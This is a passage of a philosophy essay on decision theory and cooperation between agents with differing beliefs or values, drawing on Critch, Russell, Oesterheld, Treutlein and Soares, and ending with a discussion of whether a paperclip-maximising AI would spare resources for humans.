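So far we have assumed that everyone has the same beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) proves that when one agent acts for people with different beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy must change the weights on their utilities as observations arrive.

In their example, a different Alice and Bob share a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They know they disagree, and neither changes their mind. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer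 this policy, even though one of them is certain to get nothing.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), an earlier version of this work, proves that no fixed weights can produce the policy. Neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour the cake is, so a robot with fixed weights scores the three options the same way whatever colour it sees. It would be willing to give the whole cake to either person only if those two options tied, which requires equal weights. But with equal weights, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot would split it.

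To reproduce the policy, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights give a score of 27 for handing Alice the whole cake, 20 for splitting it and 3 for handing it to Bob. Bayesians use the same arithmetic to update their beliefs. Desai and colleagues describe the robot as settling a bet. The robot must also use each person's own beliefs to predict how well an act would serve that person. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change and the robot would maximise Harsanyi's fixed sum.

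Agents can also be tempted to change the weights after an observation even when their beliefs are the same. In a case of Oesterheld's, two agents will each have two buttons but can press only one. The first button sends its owner some cake, and the second sends the other agent 20% more cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. They don't yet know which flavour they will be sending. Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, a cake of the less-preferred flavour has utility 1, and each flavour is equally likely.

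If both keep what they can, each expects 1.5. If they wait until they know the flavour and then choose weights that treat them evenly, each sends the other 1.2 cakes and each expects 1.8. If they agree on equal weights before they know the flavour and stick to them, whoever prefers the flavour gets all 2.2 cakes, and each expects 2.2. The agent who likes strawberry gets nothing if the cake turns out to be vanilla, and would then like to change the weights. Oesterheld concludes that agents should settle on weights before they learn facts like the flavour, as a UDT agent would. The robot's changing weights are consistent with this advice, because Alice and Bob approve the rule for changing them in advance.

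### Choosing before one knows one's values

An agent could go back even further, to before it knows its own values. Harsanyi used a similar idea to argue for giving everyone equal weight, which would seem reasonable if we had to choose a policy without knowing whose position we would be in.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to become a suffering-reducer or an art-lover, and that both kinds will exist and follow the policy it chooses now. Its expected utility is 3 if each kind serves its own values and 5 if each serves the other's, so it chooses the second policy. It doesn't need evidence about how a stranger will reason, because it is choosing for both kinds.

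If the chances are unequal, they act as weights. Suppose the agent is 80% likely to become a suffering-reducer. A suffering-reducer then values serving her own cause at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and helping the art-lover at 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she serves her own cause. The art-lover values serving his own cause at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and helping her at 0.8 × 5 = 4, so he works for her. She ends up with 8 units and he gets nothing. Beforehand, this plan is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than the 5 from switching. But once the art-lover knows his values, he would rather have served his own cause and got 3 units.

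An agent that doesn't know its values also lacks a common scale for them. If we multiply all the art-lover's utilities by ten, his preferences stay the same but the plan reverses. The suffering-reducer now scores helping him at 0.2 × 50 = 10, so she makes art, and he scores making art at 0.2 × 30 = 6, so he makes it too. The uncertain agent therefore faces the same weighting problem as agents who know their values. It has probabilities to start from, but must still decide how much a unit of each possible utility function counts.

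### Whether agents with alien values choose alike

Oesterheld's proposal depends on an agent's choice being evidence about the choices of agents who don't share its values. As in the case of the prisoners, it isn't obvious that two agents with different utilities run the same algorithm in the sense that matters for FDT. One possible objection is that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, who mostly want what we want and so have little to trade.

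Oesterheld replies that a decision theory such as EDT is compatible with almost any values, so agents who want very different things can still reason about cooperation in the same way. He accepts that an act done for some reason is no evidence about agents who don't recognise that reason. Most agents may never have considered superrationality, and he is willing to suppose that 99.99% of all agents don't correlate with us. Those agents would benefit from our help without returning it, but this wouldn't matter if enough of the others correlated with us.

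He also considers whether some agents are disposed to do the opposite of what we do. He doubts that many are, since there is no obvious reason why evolution would produce them. Three or more agents also can't all do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

These are good replies to the claim that our choices give us no evidence about agents unlike us, but they don't show that the evidence is strong enough. In our example, our choices must give us at least 0.6 times as much evidence about unlike agents as about agents like us. That is plausible if both kinds of agent, like the tea-drinker and the coffee-drinker, reduce their situation to a table of their own payoffs before they choose. It is less plausible if an agent's values affect how it describes its options or whether it finds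 this kind of argument convincing.

Treutlein raises a further problem. To work out what a similar agent would do if we cooperated, we have to model its reasoning while it tries to model ours. We can't first work out what our choice is evidence for and then choose, because working that out already requires us to make choices. Max Daniel, who read a draft of Treutlein's paper, connects this with his doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for people.

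If agents expect few partners with different values, their gains from cooperating can shrink quickly. Treutlein models two types of agent whose spending has diminishing returns. When utility grows with the square root of spending, halving each type's belief in the other cuts the gains to roughly a quarter of their previous size, because each type expects fewer partners and those partners also spend less on its cause. When utility grows with the logarithm of spending, the gains shrink more slowly.

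### Whether a sadist's wants should count

A sum of everyone's utilities includes those of agents who enjoy cruelty. Suppose a sadist values only cruelty and can produce either 3 units of cruelty or 5 of art. An art-lover can produce either 3 units of art or 5 of cruelty, and she dislikes a unit of cruelty twice as much as she likes a unit of art. If each produces what they value, the sadist's utility is 3 and the art-lover's is 3 − 6 = −3.

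With equal weights on these scales, each unit of cruelty adds 1 to the sum through the sadist's utility and subtracts 2 through the art-lover's, so both should make art. The sadist would then get nothing, so he has no reason to join unless his weight rises to 2.6. At that weight, the art-lover's two options score the same, so she may divide her effort between them. If she spends 80% of it on cruelty while he makes art, he gets 4, and she gets 5.6 from art but loses 8 from cruelty, for a total of −2.4. Both are better off by their own standards, but total cruelty has risen from 3 units to 4. Any deal the sadist would accept must increase total cruelty, since he wants nothing else.

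Many people would therefore give the sadist's utility no weight. Harsanyi's theorem allows that, but the sadist would then keep producing his 3 units. When discussing how to scale utilities, Oesterheld warns that if we use tricks to exclude others, this is evidence that others are excluding us. A rule that ignores only the wish to see others suffer seems less worrying, because an agent without that wish loses nothing if everybody adopts the rule. But the shared policy would no longer be neutral between utility functions, and someone would have to decide which wishes count as cruel.

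The case for including a sadist is stronger if he also enjoys something harmless. Suppose he likes music as much as cruelty, and the art-lover can make 5 units of music instead of 3 of art. If both switch, he gets 5 units of music and she gets 5 units of art, with no cruelty. But if agents can get help by giving up cruelty, they have an incentive to threaten it, which again raises the question of what to count as the outcome without an agreement.

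### Sharing a decision theory doesn't make agents generous

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (So8res) objects to the idea that agents who follow FDT or UDT will be kind to each other. He is responding to a suggestion that an AI devoted to making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons.

Soares changes Newcomb's problem so that the first box contains $1,000,000 whatever the agent chooses. An FDT agent then takes both boxes. It takes one box in the original problem only because that makes it richer. In the same way, a paperclip-maker cooperates with a similar agent in a prisoner's dilemma because it ends up with more paperclips.

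Oesterheld could agree with all of this, since he also recommends cooperation as a way for agents to get more of what they already want. The disagreement is about whether a powerful AI system would gain anything by helping people. Suppose it wants paperclips, and can make either 3 units of them or 5 units of what people want. If people can't make paperclips for it, or if its choice gives it no evidence about theirs, it loses 3 units of paperclips by helping them and gains nothing, even if it follows the same decision theory as they do.

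One reply is based on Oesterheld's point that agents may have reason to help those who can't help them. The AI system might spare some resources for people if its generosity towards them is evidence that powerful agents elsewhere are making paperclips. This requires that some distant agents share or sympathise with human values and have something to offer. Soares thinks people would then be relying on aliens to be capable and kind, rather than making a trade with the AI.

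A more speculative reply is that the AI system might follow a version of UDT that chooses as the system would have chosen before it knew its own values. It would then give some weight to human values, because it might have had them. But an AI system that already knows it wants paperclips would expect to lose paperclips by adopting this version, unless adopting it were evidence that other agents were doing the same. If it were, the system could cooperate with those agents directly, without pretending not to know what it wants. If its designers built it to choose this way from the start, how far it served human values would depend on the weights they gave to the values it might have had.
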